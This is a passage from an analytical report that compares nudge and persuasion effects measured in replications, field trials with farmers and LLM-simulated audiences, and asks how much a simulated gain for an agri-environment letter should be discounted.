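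Wider reviews also disagree about whether the average effect is above zero after correction for publication bias. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, drew on 6,327 randomised trials in health, finance and sustainability, including trials of incentives. The average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction, with strong evidence that it was still above zero. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes another review, which covered 14 nudge meta-analyses. Its corrected average could not be distinguished from zero, and it found no reliable way to identify the contexts where nudges work.

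### From an average to a forecast

Dividing the corrected average by the uncorrected one gives an unreliable discount for forecasts, because the result depends on the correction method. For all the climate studies together, the ratio is 0 with PET and PEESE and 0.69 without them, from the same 144 effects. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the RoBMA ratios are 0 for information nudges, 0.05 for assistance and 0.21 for structure. A forecaster who multiplied by 0 would predict that no informative letter works, which Maier and colleagues do not believe.

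The distributions behind the averages are more useful. Under the RoBMA estimates, about one in five reminders would raise sign-up from 20 percent to 23 percent or more, and nearly as many would lower it by a similar amount. The predicted share that lower sign-up depends on the assumption that effects are distributed symmetrically, which Schimmack disputes, and an office may reasonably doubt that so many polite reminders put people off. But some nudges do backfire. The 2025 review by Szaszi and colleagues describes a trial in which people who were sent a ready-made appointment for a colonoscopy attended less often than people who had to book their own.

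Knowing the type of nudge helps predict its effect, but only roughly. Defaults are among the most dependable nudges, yet when researchers tested one default on 11 groups of participants, its effect ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9. Even without publication bias, an office that used one group's result to predict another's could be wrong by a factor of four.

The office can also use these distributions to judge its simulated gain before any farmer sees the letter. If the 10-point gain were real, the letter would be stronger than about four in five of the nudges that academics have tested and 99 in 100 reminders.

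## Persuasion experiments repeated and moved into the field

A letter explaining to farmers how wild margins shelter the insects that eat aphids makes an argument, so Parmer would not count it as a nudge. Researchers tested arguments on people long before language models could write them, using two kinds of test that are easy to confuse. One repeats an experiment on new participants with the same message, question and setting, to check whether the first result was due to chance or to the particular people in it. The other takes a message that changed answers in a survey and tries it on people going about their lives. An effect may be fully reproduced in the first kind of test but disappear in the second.

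### The same experiment on new people

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, repeated 274 positive findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in psychology, economics, political science and related fields. The typical repeat was almost certain to detect an effect of the original size. Only 49 percent of the papers replicated, meaning they gave a significant result in the original direction. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell 58 percent, from 0.25 to 0.10, a replication ratio of 0.42. In psychology the median fell from 0.29 to 0.11, a ratio of 0.38, and in political science from 0.16 to 0.05, a ratio of 0.31. Earlier projects of this kind had found effects about half the original size on average.

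The paper also gives an 82 percent reduction in shared variance, the square of the correlation. A forecaster who used that figure as a discount would in effect be discounting twice.

The publication filter can explain much of the drop. The median original study had 206 participants, and a study of that size reaches significance only if its correlation is above about 0.14, which is higher than the 0.10 found in the repeats. Tyner and colleagues expected some decline because they repeated only positive findings.

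Their results also suggest an alternative to multiplying by a ratio, which is to predict the same effect for every repeat. Where the team collected new data, the median effect fell from 0.28 to 0.11. Where they used existing data that the original researchers had not analysed, it fell from 0.13 to 0.10. The ratios are very different (0.39 and 0.77), but the median repeat effects are almost the same. Predicting 0.10 for both groups would have been more accurate than multiplying both by 0.42. The original effects still have some predictive value, because larger ones tended to have larger repeats (a rank correlation of 0.43).

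Effects found in online experiments have also shrunk when the experiments were repeated. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024) reports repeats of 26 experiments published in the journal PNAS, all run on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. Of the 26, 54 percent held up, and the average effect was 45 percent of the original. Before the repeats, 162 social scientists had traded in a market on which of 41 such experiments would hold up. Ten of the 12 they rated highest did, compared with four of the 12 they rated lowest. Experts could therefore partly predict which effects would last, and applying the same discount to every effect makes no use of that knowledge.

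### Why survey experiments held up better

Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, found almost no shrinkage in a different group of studies, 27 pairs of survey experiments. These experiments typically show people different texts and then ask about their attitudes. The original in each pair used a national sample of Americans, and the repeat gave the same materials to a convenience sample (people who are easy to recruit) of Mechanical Turk workers.

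Earlier work on the same pairs had shown that the average effects agreed closely. Coppock and colleagues looked at 16 subgroups, such as women, Republicans and people over 60. For each unit of effect among the Mechanical Turk workers, the national effect was between 0.71 and 1.01 units, depending on the subgroup, so the repeats found effects about as large as the originals or slightly larger. None of the 393 comparisons found two significant effects in opposite directions.

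One likely reason is that journals had less influence on which studies were in the collection. Many came from Time-Sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, a programme that runs researchers' experiments on national samples, and the collection was not limited to published work. Of the 393 subgroup effects in the originals, 156 (40 percent) were significant. In a sample of 200 papers from the journals that Tyner and colleagues studied, about 90 percent of the results were significant. A lower share is expected for subgroups because they are small, but the gap is still large.

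The samples were also bigger. Coppock and colleagues analysed 69,599 observations, an average of about 1,300 for each of the 54 samples. They originally reported 101,745 survey responses, but according to the *Errata* to their paper, that total included respondents who were not part of the experiment.

The plainness of the messages probably helped too, although the study didn't test this. Someone who reads an argument about a policy and is then asked about that policy is unlikely to miss the point. A laboratory study that tries to change behaviour through a passing mood or an unnoticed cue depends on many more details. Running the studies online can't be the explanation, since the PNAS experiments were also online.

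Coppock and colleagues attribute their results to different people responding to the same text in much the same way. Within a single experiment, most subgroup effects were close to the overall average, and the subgroups that responded most in the national sample were usually not the ones that responded most on Mechanical Turk. That would explain why changing the participants made so little difference, but not why the original effects weren't inflated, which sample size and selection explain better.

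Among real people, differences in response by age, education and politics were mostly too small to detect. Dsouza and colleagues' simulated farmers did respond differently to the same message depending on how they were described, but that may not mean each type of farmer needs a separate letter. A farmer's attitude to risk may matter more than age, education or politics, but the office would need evidence from real farmers before paying for three versions.

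Coppock and colleagues stress that they changed only the participants. They kept the texts, questions and survey setting the same, so we can't infer from their result how much of an effect would remain if people received the text as a letter in the post.

### Campaign contact in real elections

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising in American election campaigns, and added nine new ones. In the 40 existing experiments, contact in the last two months before a general election moved candidate choice by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800 (95 percent interval −0.29 to 0.55).

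Unread leaflets can't account for all of this. In Kalla and Broockman's own randomised experiments, canvassers spoke to people on their doorsteps about either the election or an unrelated subject, and the researchers compared only people who had answered the door. Everyone in the treated group had therefore met a canvasser, yet the average effect near the 2016 election was almost exactly zero. Poor canvassing is also an unlikely explanation, because the same organisation had raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a Philadelphia primary the year before.

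Kalla and Broockman argue that voters are hard to persuade late in a general election because they can simply follow the party label and have already heard most of the arguments from both sides. If this is right, the same contact should work better when there is no party label or when the campaign has barely begun.

The results fit both predictions. In votes on ballot measures, where no party's name appears beside the options, the average effect was 3.2 points. One study of mailings about 12 ballot measures found effects between −0.25 and 2.8 points. In party primaries the average was higher, at 4.5 points, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

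The evidence on timing comes from experiments that measured the effect of early contact more than once and then tested similar contact near the election. The figures below are in percentage points.

| Contact | Early, measured at once | Early, measured later | Near the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail in state legislature races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television advertising in Texas | 5.4 | −0.2 | No effect found |
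| Canvassing in Ohio's Senate race | 6.0 | −0.1 | −0.8 |

None of the results in the last two columns differs significantly from zero. The effect of the television advertising was gone within a week. Most survey experiments stop after the first measurement, which here would have shown three successful campaigns. Kalla and Broockman suggest that this is one reason why survey experiments often find persuasion when field experiments rarely do. Another is that survey experiments tend to ask about issues, and people may be easier to persuade on issues than on their choice of candidate.

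A letter about field margins is more like a ballot measure than a Senate race, because it carries no party label and may face no organised opposition. The zero effect found in general elections is therefore too low an estimate for it. But the 3.2-point effect comes from people who only had to vote differently, whereas a farmer who agrees with the letter still has to give up some land.

Effects do not always collapse outside the laboratory either. A footnote in *Generalizing from survey experiments conducted on Mechanical Turk* cites a 2015 analysis by Alexander Coppock and Donald Green, who compared published pairs of laboratory and field studies and found that the results corresponded strongly. This can mean that larger laboratory effects go with larger field effects, even if the two are not equal in size.

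### The "be a voter" experiments

Campaigns can raise turnout more reliably than they can change votes, but a famous turnout effect also failed in larger tests. In 2011 the psychologist Christopher Bryan and three colleagues reported two experiments in which people took a ten-question online survey the day before an election or early on election day. Some participants answered questions about whether it was important "to be a voter", and others about whether it was important "to vote". According to official records, the noun wording raised turnout by 14 percentage points among 88 people in California and by 11 points among 214 people in New Jersey. If the groups were equal in size, both differences were a little over two standard errors from zero, so they narrowly passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

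These effects were very large for the field. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016), in *Subtle linguistic cues may not affect voter behavior*, cite an average gain of about 0.5 points from a piece of non-partisan mail and 2.9 points from a volunteer's phone call. They had callers ask 4,468 registered voters the same questions before primary elections in three states. Turnout was 30.1 percent with the noun and 31.1 percent with the verb, a difference of −1.0 point (interval −3.8 to 1.8). The noun did produce more favourable answers about voting on seven of the ten questions, so it would have looked successful in a survey experiment.

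Bryan and his colleagues objected that few people care about being a voter in a dull primary. Gerber's team then tried the wording in more prominent elections in 2015 and again reported no effect. In *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) reanalysed the data from this second test. They pointed out that the data included people surveyed on election day, some of whom had probably already voted, and that the main analysis adjusted for 95 variables, many of them closely related. They excluded the people surveyed on election day, ran 270 versions of the analysis and got a median effect of 3.6 points.

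If Bryan and colleagues are right, the wording works, and 3.6 points is a large effect for a change that costs nothing. But their estimate is still only 0.26 to 0.33 times the effects first reported, so even on this most favourable reading, a forecast based on the 2011 results would have been too high by a factor of three or four.

The third test makes that reading harder to accept. In *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*, Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020) used the 2016 presidential election to address the objection about dull contests. They fixed their analysis in advance and, as in the original, used an online survey on the day before the vote. Among the 1,678 people who got one of the two wordings, turnout was 2.6 points lower with the noun. The standard error was 2.0 points, so the result is compatible with no effect or a very small gain, but hard to reconcile with a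 gain of 3.6 points and incompatible with a gain of 11.

The case matters for optimised messages because ECHO-MIMIC's mutation step makes edits like replacing "vote" with "be a voter". A simulated audience may respond strongly to such an edit, as people did in their phone survey answers, even though it has almost no effect on what people do.

### Where the effect goes

Between a survey and a letterbox, an effect can shrink at several points.

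The first reason messages lose effect in the field is that some people never take them in. Survey participants are paid to read a message, but people at home can throw it away. Bryan and colleagues describe a test of different appeals for a Korean charity, in which 11.8 percent of people who received a letter donated. When other researchers repeated the test with a mass email, fewer than 1 in 50,000 recipients donated. With so few donations, the researchers could learn almost nothing from the second test about which appeal was better.

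People who open a letter may still give it only part of their attention. Survey participants see the text alone on a screen and answer questions about it immediately, whereas a farmer may skim a letter between phone calls. None of the experiments above measures this loss of attention separately, so a forecaster has to guess its effect or account for it by counting fewer people as readers.

Then other people respond to the message. A neighbour may say that the margins fill with thistles, or a farmers' union may advise members to wait for a better offer. Kalla and Broockman point out that opponents in a trial don't know who is in the treated group, so they can't aim their answers at it. The message loses effect because both groups hear the wider debate, and one more argument adds little to what they have already heard.

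The effect shrinks further over time, as it did with the Texas advertisements. How much this matters depends on when the person has to act. If the sign-up form comes with the letter, a farmer can return it that day, and a change of mind three weeks later may come too late. If enrolment doesn't open until spring, months later, the letter's effect has to last until then.

Finally, people who say they will act may not. For example, people who got the "be a voter" wording gave more favourable answers but then voted at about the same rate as everyone else.

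A short calculation shows how quickly these losses add up. Suppose a letter changes the decision of farmers who read it by 4 percentage points, 30 percent of recipients read it, and half of the effect is left when enrolment opens some weeks later. The effect across everyone on the mailing list is then

4 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.6 percentage points

These inputs are illustrative and don't come from a study of farmers. With 10,000 letters, they give 60 extra sign-ups, compared with 400 if the 4 points applied to the whole list. If the 4 points measure only what farmers say they will do, there will be even fewer extra sign-ups.

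The result depends heavily on the inputs. If between 20 and 50 percent of farmers read the letter, and between a quarter and three quarters of the effect remains, the 4-point effect shrinks to between 0.2 and 1.5 points. The office could easily narrow this range by finding out how many farmers opened its last few letters.

The forecaster also has to know which losses a measured effect already includes. Kalla and Broockman's canvassing results cover only people who answered the door, so a campaign that reaches a third of its list should divide them by three to estimate the effect across the whole list. An effect measured across everyone who was sent a letter already allows for the people who threw it away, so multiplying it by 0.30 would discount for them twice.

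In the main example, the ratio is 0.6 divided by 4, or 0.15. It is close to the 0.16 for nudges only by coincidence, because none of the loss here comes from publication bias. If the office enclosed the form with the letter, it would avoid the loss over time and its ratio would double to 0.30.

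## Messages tried on real farmers

Trials with farmers are the closest human benchmark for the agricultural office's letter, but only a handful have been run in rich countries. In most of those, the choice of wording made no detectable difference.

### A farmer's testimonial in Sweden

In April 2022, the Swedish Board of Agriculture posted cards to 7,285 members of its advice programme in a randomised trial, reported in *Nudging fails to increase conservation actions among farmers* (Correa, Gsottbauer and Nordén, 2025). Half of the farmers got a card with the photo and testimonial of a fellow farmer who had adopted wildlife-friendly practices. It presented flower strips and natural field edges as small, cheap steps that other farmers would approve of. The rest got the programme's usual card, which was mainly about nutrients and manure. Both cards had a QR code for the same sign-up page. The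 new card's peer example and easy first steps resemble the social proof and low-risk trials that worked best on simulated farmers.

The outcome was whether a farmer asked for a free advisory visit within 12 months. Of the farmers who got the usual card, 0.49 percent did, compared with 0.38 percent of those who got the testimonial. The difference is −0.11 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of −0.41 to 0.19, calculated from the two rates. Even at the top of that interval, 10,000 testimonial cards would produce 19 more requests than 10,000 usual cards.

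The relative effect is much less certain. Only 32 farmers in the whole trial asked for a visit, so the data are compatible with anything from about 60 percent fewer requests to 55 percent more. The trial rules out a gain of 1.4 percentage points, the average in the American government trials. It does not rule out the average relative gain in those trials, 8 percent, which would have been 0.04 percentage points here.

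Based on earlier campaigns, Correa and colleagues expected 5 to 10 percent of farmers to ask for a visit, and thought the new card might raise the share from 5 percent to 10. The actual share was less than a tenth of their lowest estimate. They were this far off even with the programme's own records, so the office should not rely on its assumption that 20 percent of farmers would sign up anyway.

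Correa and colleagues suggest the card failed because of inertia and because it didn't stand out. Farmers have little attention to spare, and in spring 2022 they were dealing with a jump in fertiliser prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. These explanations are plausible, but the trial did not test them. The two cards also differed in colour and in how they displayed the QR code, so a weaker design could have hidden a small benefit from the testimonial.

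The new card seemed to work better for farmers who already had flower strips (p = 0.015), and Correa and colleagues recommend more targeted messages. But they compared six subgroups, and if the tests were independent, at least one would give a p-value this low by chance about 9 percent of the time. With 32 requests in total, the evidence is too weak to justify writing a separate letter for each type of farmer.

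### Letters about skylarks in Slovenia

Two trials in Slovenia tested letters about a scheme much like the office's. Farmers who join it leave small unsown patches in their fields where skylarks can feed and mate. To make a patch, the farmer only has to switch off the sowing machine for a few metres. The patches take up about 0.5 percent of the cropped area, the scheme pays €60 per hectare, and the contract lasts a year.

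The agriculture ministry wrote to all roughly 4,500 eligible farmers in September 2022 and again a year later. Alif, Novak and colleagues (2025), in *Can information framing increase farmers' uptake of Eco-schemes*, randomly varied only a short passage in the letters. In the first year, one version said that joining would help the skylark population grow, and another that not joining would contribute to its decline. In the second year, one version said that farmers in the area had enrolled "as much as" 1,041 hectares, and another "only" 1,041. The control letters left these passages out.

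The table shows the share of farmers who enrolled. The effects are in percentage points, and the intervals follow from the enrolment counts.

| Passage in the letter | With passage | Control | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining helps skylarks | 2.2% | 3.0% | −0.8 | −2.0 to 0.4 |
| Not joining harms skylarks | 2.3% | 3.0% | −0.7 | −1.9 to 0.5 |
| "As much as" 1,041 hectares | 5.7% | 7.6% | −1.9 | −3.7 to −0.1 |
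| "Only" 1,041 hectares | 6.7% | 7.6% | −0.9 | −2.7 to 1.0 |

All four versions did slightly worse than the plain letter. Alif and colleagues had expected the "as much as" version to raise enrolment, but it did worst relative to its control. That result would just pass the usual significance threshold if it were the only comparison. They were making several comparisons, so they set a stricter threshold, which the result doesn't pass. It is therefore only weak evidence that the passage put farmers off.

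One explanation they offer is that farmers paid attention to the number, which was the same in both versions, rather than the words around it. The 1,041 hectares were less than 3 percent of the eligible arable land, so a farmer who knew the area could conclude that almost everyone had turned down the scheme. This is a general problem for social proof in a new scheme. A program that searches for persuasive messages may find that "most of your neighbours have joined" works best, but that will usually be false in the first few years.

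A discount based on how much nudge effects shrink could not have predicted these results, because multiplying a predicted gain by a number between zero and one cannot produce a loss. If a simulated audience had given the "as much as" version a gain of 5 points, for example, the ratio of the human effect to the simulated one would be about −0.4.

Enrolment across all the groups rose from 2.5 percent in the first year to 6.7 percent in the second, a bigger change than any of the four passages is likely to have made in either direction. The result also depends on which outcome is measured. Farmers who got the letter about helping skylarks enrolled less often, but those who did enrol put in about 14 hectares each, compared with 7 in the control group. Only 32 farmers who got that letter enrolled, and the difference was no longer significant once Alif and colleagues adjusted for farm size and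 other characteristics.

### Reminders and comparisons with neighbours

A larger American trial had a more encouraging result. The Conservation Reserve Program pays landowners a yearly rent to stop farming environmentally sensitive cropland. *Gathering Experimental Evidence To Improve the Design of Agricultural Programs* (Lynch, Hellerstein and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of the program's outreach letters involving 100,000 eligible farmers. One version was a plain reminder. Another added the number of participants in the farmer's state, and a third also appealed to a social norm, explaining how wildlife-friendly planting improves water quality so that "everyone wins".

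Farmers whose contracts were about to expire offered land more often if they got a letter, and the three versions of the letter worked equally well. Wallander, Ferraro and Higgins (2017), in *Addressing Participant Inattention in Federal Programs*, estimate that sending reminders at every sign-up period would bring in offers of another 420,000 acres in a programme of 25 million. If each contract comes up for renewal once over that time, the effect is about 1.7 percentage points, measured as a share of land, not of farmers. Lynch and colleagues' figures imply about 2.1 percentage points. The effect is small but well worth it, since each additional offer cost about $39.

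The letters had no detectable effect on eligible farmers who were not already in the programme. Most farmers on the office's list are probably in this group.

*Can we nudge farmers into saving water* (Chabé-Ferret, Le Coent and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in the summer of 2017 with 200 farmers in France who had smart water meters. The treated farmers got a weekly text message showing how much irrigation water they and their neighbours had used. Average use did not change significantly, and the results rule out a medium or large effect. Fewer treated farmers used more than 80 percent of their quota, but fewer also used no water at all. Learning that their neighbours were irrigating may have encouraged some farmers to start.

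Alif and colleagues also mention two later French trials. In one, a comparison with other farmers reduced enrolment in an environmental scheme. In the other, information about average pesticide use improved how farmers used pesticides, but only briefly. The table compares the main trials.

| Trial | Farmers | What differed | Outcome | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 2022 | 7,285 | Testimonial or usual card | Asked for a visit | −0.1 |
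| Slovenia, 2022 | About 4,400 | Passage on helping or harming skylarks | Enrolled | −0.8 and −0.7 |
| Slovenia, 2023 | About 4,400 | Passage on local enrolment | Enrolled | −1.9 and −0.9 |
| United States, expiring contracts | Part of 100,000 | Letter or no letter | Offered land | About 2, by area |
| United States, not enrolled | Part of 100,000 | Letter or no letter | Offered land | None detected |
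| France, 2017 | 200 | Weekly texts or none | Water used | No significant change in the average |

### Why the reminders worked

The American reminders worked on people who already knew the programme and had once decided it suited them. Wallander and colleagues conclude that some of these farmers had simply not been paying attention. The same letters, from the same sender, had no effect on farmers outside the programme. That contrast is better evidence than any comparison between countries, and it fits Saccardo and colleagues' view that nudges mostly help people who already mean to act.

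Messages that asked for less did not consistently work better in these trials. The Swedish card asked only for a free visit and failed, while the American reminder asked for a long contract and succeeded. The free visit may not have seemed like a small step, since it ends with a three-year plan of conservation work that the farmer may not want. A small request did work in another American trial, in which letters and postcards raised turnout in elections to local farm committees.

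The sender doesn't explain the difference either, because public bodies sent the letters and cards in Sweden, Slovenia and the United States. Alif and colleagues cite evidence that information from public agencies is more effective than campaigns by farm advisers or banks. None of the trials in the table tested this by sending the same text under different names. The Swedish trial came closest by putting a fellow farmer's face on the card, which did not help.

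Appeals to social norms have the weakest record. They did not make the American reminder more effective and may have reduced enrolment in Slovenia. Farmers seem to expect this. In *Farmers' Acceptability and Perceived Efficacy of Green Nudges*, Barba, Picard and colleagues (2025) asked more than 500 European farmers to rate different nudges. The farmers considered reminders the most acceptable and effective, and social norms were among their least favourite.

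Very few Slovenian farmers had heard of skylark patches before the scheme began, so the ministry's letters may have prompted many of the enrolments by telling farmers about the patches. The trials can't show how many, because every eligible farmer got a letter. The control letter contained all the practical facts, so the trials measured only the effect of the extra passage.

The office therefore needs to know whether its simulated rise from 20 to 30 percent compares the new letter with no letter or with its old one. If the comparison is with no letter, some of the gain may come from telling farmers that the scheme exists, which a plain letter would do just as well. If it is with the old letter, the whole gain comes from the wording, and the field trials give little reason to expect such a gain from real farmers.

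### What wording can't change

A typical farmer stood to gain little from the payment for skylark patches. The median farm in the first trial had 3.2 hectares of eligible arable land, so it could earn at most €192 a year. Only some crops qualify, and in 2022 they covered 45 percent of the eligible land. At that share, the payment would be about €86. Alif, Novak and colleagues note in *Enhancing Eco-Scheme Participation* that farmers worry about lower yields, weeds and more difficult cultivation, and that the payment may not cover the risk and effort. A paragraph about skylarks doesn't change the payment, risk or effort, but it may matter to a farmer who likes birds and was already close to joining.

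Water prices may have had a similar influence in the French trial. In one river basin, farmers paid a flat €24 per hectare for water up to their quota and €0.14 per cubic metre beyond it. A farmer who used less than the quota saved no money by cutting back further, and risked a smaller maize crop. In some other basins, a charge per cubic metre began at 80 to 85 percent of the quota. The texts seem to have reduced use mainly among farmers near or above that level, where using less water also saved money. Chabé-Ferret and colleagues don't separate the two influences, but Correa and colleagues cite other work in which messages about saving resources often worked only when costs also changed substantially.

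Contract terms also make farmers harder to persuade. To enroll land in the Conservation Reserve Program, a farmer must agree to give up its crops for years, and the government may reject the offer. Wallander et al. (2023) explain that farmers can improve their chances by promising a better conservation practice or accepting a lower rent, but both make the deal less attractive. A reminder can't make the offer worthwhile for a farmer who would lose money on it.

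This limits what a letter can do if it only draws attention to an offer. Suppose a scheme would suit 12 percent of farmers, and 7 percent would join without a letter. Even a perfect letter could add only 5 percentage points. If 30 percent of farmers read it, and those who have overlooked the scheme are as likely to read it as anyone else, it would add at most 1.5 points. To raise uptake above 12 percent, the office would have to change the offer, for example by paying more or doing some of the work. A simulated farmer can agree to convert land without losing a crop or a day's labour, so a simulation won't show this limit unless it accounts for those losses realistically.

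The BEATLES project (2025) tested money and social norms in separate experiments, in which farmers decided how much land to give to climate-friendly practices. In one, both a tax and a price premium raised that amount relative to a control group, while in the other, a social-norm message had no significant effect relative to its own control group. Farmers allocated more land after receiving the message than before, but that comparison leaves out the control group, so the change could have other causes. Because the experiments were separate, they don't show how much better money would work than a norm message on the same farmers.

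### Simulated farmers and surveyed farmers

No published study appears to have given the same persuasive message to simulated and real farmers and compared the results. The closest study is *LLM-Enabled Reconstruction of Farmer Fertilizer-Reduction Responses Under Policy Scenarios* (2026), which is about subsidies rather than messages. The researchers surveyed 82 farming households in China and asked how much they would reduce their fertiliser use at four subsidy levels. They then gave a language model a description of each household and three of its four answers, and had the model predict the fourth.

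Each answer was a range, such as a cut of 10 to 20 percent. The researchers scored each prediction by dividing the overlap between the predicted and actual ranges by the total span they cover. If a farmer answered 10 to 20 percent and the model predicted 13 to 23, the overlap would be 7 points out of 13, a score of 0.54. The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, averaged 0.528, ahead of all 14 conventional methods in the comparison.

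That result is a weaker test of simulated farmers than it first seems, because the best method relied heavily on answers the farmer had already given. It took the known answers on either side of the missing one and had the model decide only how to spread the change between them. When a subsidy level had a known answer on only one side, the method first filled the gap with a straight-line estimate. The models' direct predictions were less consistent. With the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, a third of the movement in the predicted responses was in the wrong direction, with farmers cutting fertiliser less as the subsidy rose. The researchers point out that a real farmer's response may sometimes dip too, but across the survey, larger subsidies went with larger cuts.

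The study did not test simulations of farmers from personas alone, where an office has no earlier answers to rely on. It also compared predictions with what farmers said they would do rather than what they did. It therefore can't provide a human-to-simulated ratio for a letter's effect, or even show whether a model would predict the direction of that effect correctly.

Studies in this field often don't compare their results with real behaviour. *A Critical Review of Generative Social Simulations* (2025) found that many studies using language models as simulated people judge the results only by whether they seem believable. Believable behaviour can also come directly from the prompt, as with Dsouza and colleagues' personas. In *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025), for example, the prompt makes each simulated irrigation farmer altruistic,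 rational or something in between.

Researchers could begin to fill the gap without a new mailing by showing each version of the Slovenian letters, whose passages are public, to simulated farmers with the same range of farm sizes and ages as the real recipients. A good simulator would predict enrolment of about 3 percent in the first year and 8 percent in the second with the plain letters, and no noticeable gain from the added passages. The model's training data would have to end before the results appeared, since a newer model might have been trained on them.

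## Simulated and human answers to the same experiments

Nobody has yet shown the Slovenian letters to simulated farmers, but researchers have compared simulated and human answers in dozens of survey experiments. In the largest comparison, published in *Nature* in July 2026, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 experiments on Americans. The model was good at telling strong effects from weak ones, but the effects it predicted were about twice as large as the real ones.

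### Seventy survey experiments

The 70 experiments measured 469 effects on 119,330 people, and all used nationally representative samples and analysis plans fixed in advance. For each experiment, Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of an imaginary respondent, the text one group had read and the survey question, and asked it to estimate how that person would answer.

The simulated and human effects correlated at about 0.85, as in the 2024 working paper by Hewitt and colleagues, which covered slightly fewer people. The correlation is unlikely to come from GPT-4 having memorised the results, because in the working paper it was 0.90 for unpublished experiments that could not have appeared in the model's training data.

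The simulated effect sizes were less accurate. The economist Steve Bickley, describing the *Nature* paper, says the simulated effects were around twice as large as the real ones. In the working paper, the simulated effects fitted the human ones best when multiplied by 0.56. This scaling factor is roughly a human-to-simulated ratio and is based on hundreds of effects, whereas El and Zou's ratio of 1.05 came from one pair of models.

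The factor reduces the simulated gain for the agricultural office's letter from 10 percentage points to 5.6. The nudge ratio of 0.16 would reduce it to 1.6, which is far too low if GPT-4's record is a guide. But the 5.6 points represent additional farmers who would tell a survey that they would sign up. The office would still have to allow for those who never open the envelope or return the form. Nobody chose the messages in these experiments for their simulated scores, so the factor doesn't account for the winner's curse, and a letter that won a long search should do worse than the factor predicts.

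Human forecasters also overestimated effects on average in *Forecasting Social Science*, which analyses 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which have results. Their average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be large. GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts in the 70 experiments, and Bickley reports that combining the two worked better than either alone. An office could do the same by adding predictions from a few farm advisers. It would still need to shrink the result, because the average of two forecasts that are both too high is also too high.

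GPT-4 has a similar record with psychology experiments. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) summarises work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 percent of published main effects, often at a larger size than in people. It also produced significant effects where the original studies had found none. Simulations can easily do this because, with enough personas, even a trivial difference becomes significant. GPT-4 did worse on interactions, reproducing only 46 to 63 percent of them. In an interaction, one factor changes the effect of another. For example, a letter might work better on young farmers than on old ones.

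Models do not exaggerate all effects equally, though. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) found that simulated samples seldom reproduced findings that had failed to replicate in people, but did reproduce some that had replicated.

### Ranking messages that resemble each other

A model can score well across unlike experiments and still misrank every pair of similar messages, as in these invented effects, in percentage points.

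| Experiment | Version | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax reform argument | A | 1 | 3 |
| Tax reform argument | B | 2 | 2 |
| Recycling appeal | A | 6 | 13 |
| Recycling appeal | B | 7 | 12 |
| Facts about a new vaccine | A | 11 | 23 |
| Facts about a new vaccine | B | 12 | 22 |

The correlation across the six rows is 0.98, but the model ranks the weaker version higher every time. The correlation is high because the model correctly predicts that people change their answers about an unfamiliar vaccine more readily than their answers about tax. That doesn't help the office, which has only one topic.

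Megastudies are a harder test, because their messages share one outcome and one population. The *Nature* paper covers 15 of them, with 606 effects. The correlations between simulated and human effects were lower than in the main archive, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. The working paper by Hewitt and colleagues covers nine megastudies with 346 effects, and reports a correlation of 0.61 for survey megastudies and 0.33 for field megastudies. Both figures are adjusted for sampling noise in the human results, which would otherwise lower any forecaster's correlation.

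If simulated and true effects follow a joint normal distribution, the chance of picking the better of two messages drawn at random is

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

where ρ is the correlation. That gives 71 percent for the survey megastudies and 61 percent for the field ones, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. In the selection formula, the fall from 0.61 to 0.33 nearly halves the expected gain from choosing the top-scoring letter.

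Even these correlations may be too high for rewrites of a single letter, since the treatments in a megastudy can differ a great deal.

Bickley notes that the same method can pick out the most harmful messages in an existing set, even if the model won't write such messages.

### People, their copies and invented people

The exaggeration was far larger in an experiment on environmental persuasion. Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, compared three kinds of participant: real American adults, "simulated" personas built from those adults' profiles, and "synthetic" personas that a program made up.

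Each participant either read a fixed text about climate change and plastic or chatted with a bot for up to five rounds. One of the bot's two versions asked about the participant's age, hobbies and views and adapted to the answers. Each text or chat used one of four strategies, such as asking participants to picture their future selves or appealing to their sense of right and wrong.

The paper reports its number of participants inconsistently. The abstract gives a total of 3,200 but also says each of the three groups had 1,200, which makes 3,600. After exclusions there were 1,129 people, 1,129 simulated participants and 1,200 synthetic ones, or 3,458 altogether. The degrees of freedom in most of the combined regressions imply 3,398. These gaps are too small to matter for the main result.

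One outcome was sustainable consumption, a set of questions about green shopping that participants answered before and after. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rose by 0.0165 among people, 0.1387 among simulated participants and 0.2463 among synthetic ones. The ratios are

people / simulated = 0.0165 / 0.1387 = 0.12

people / synthetic = 0.0165 / 0.2463 = 0.07

The copies of real people therefore moved about 8 times as much as the people themselves, and the invented people about 15 times as much. Using real profiles left most of the exaggeration in place. The ratio of human to simulated movement also depends on the outcome. By the paper's figures for the non-adaptive chat, the ratio for intentions to act is 0.06 with the copies and 0.04 with the invented people, while for support for climate policies it is 0.28 and 0.14.

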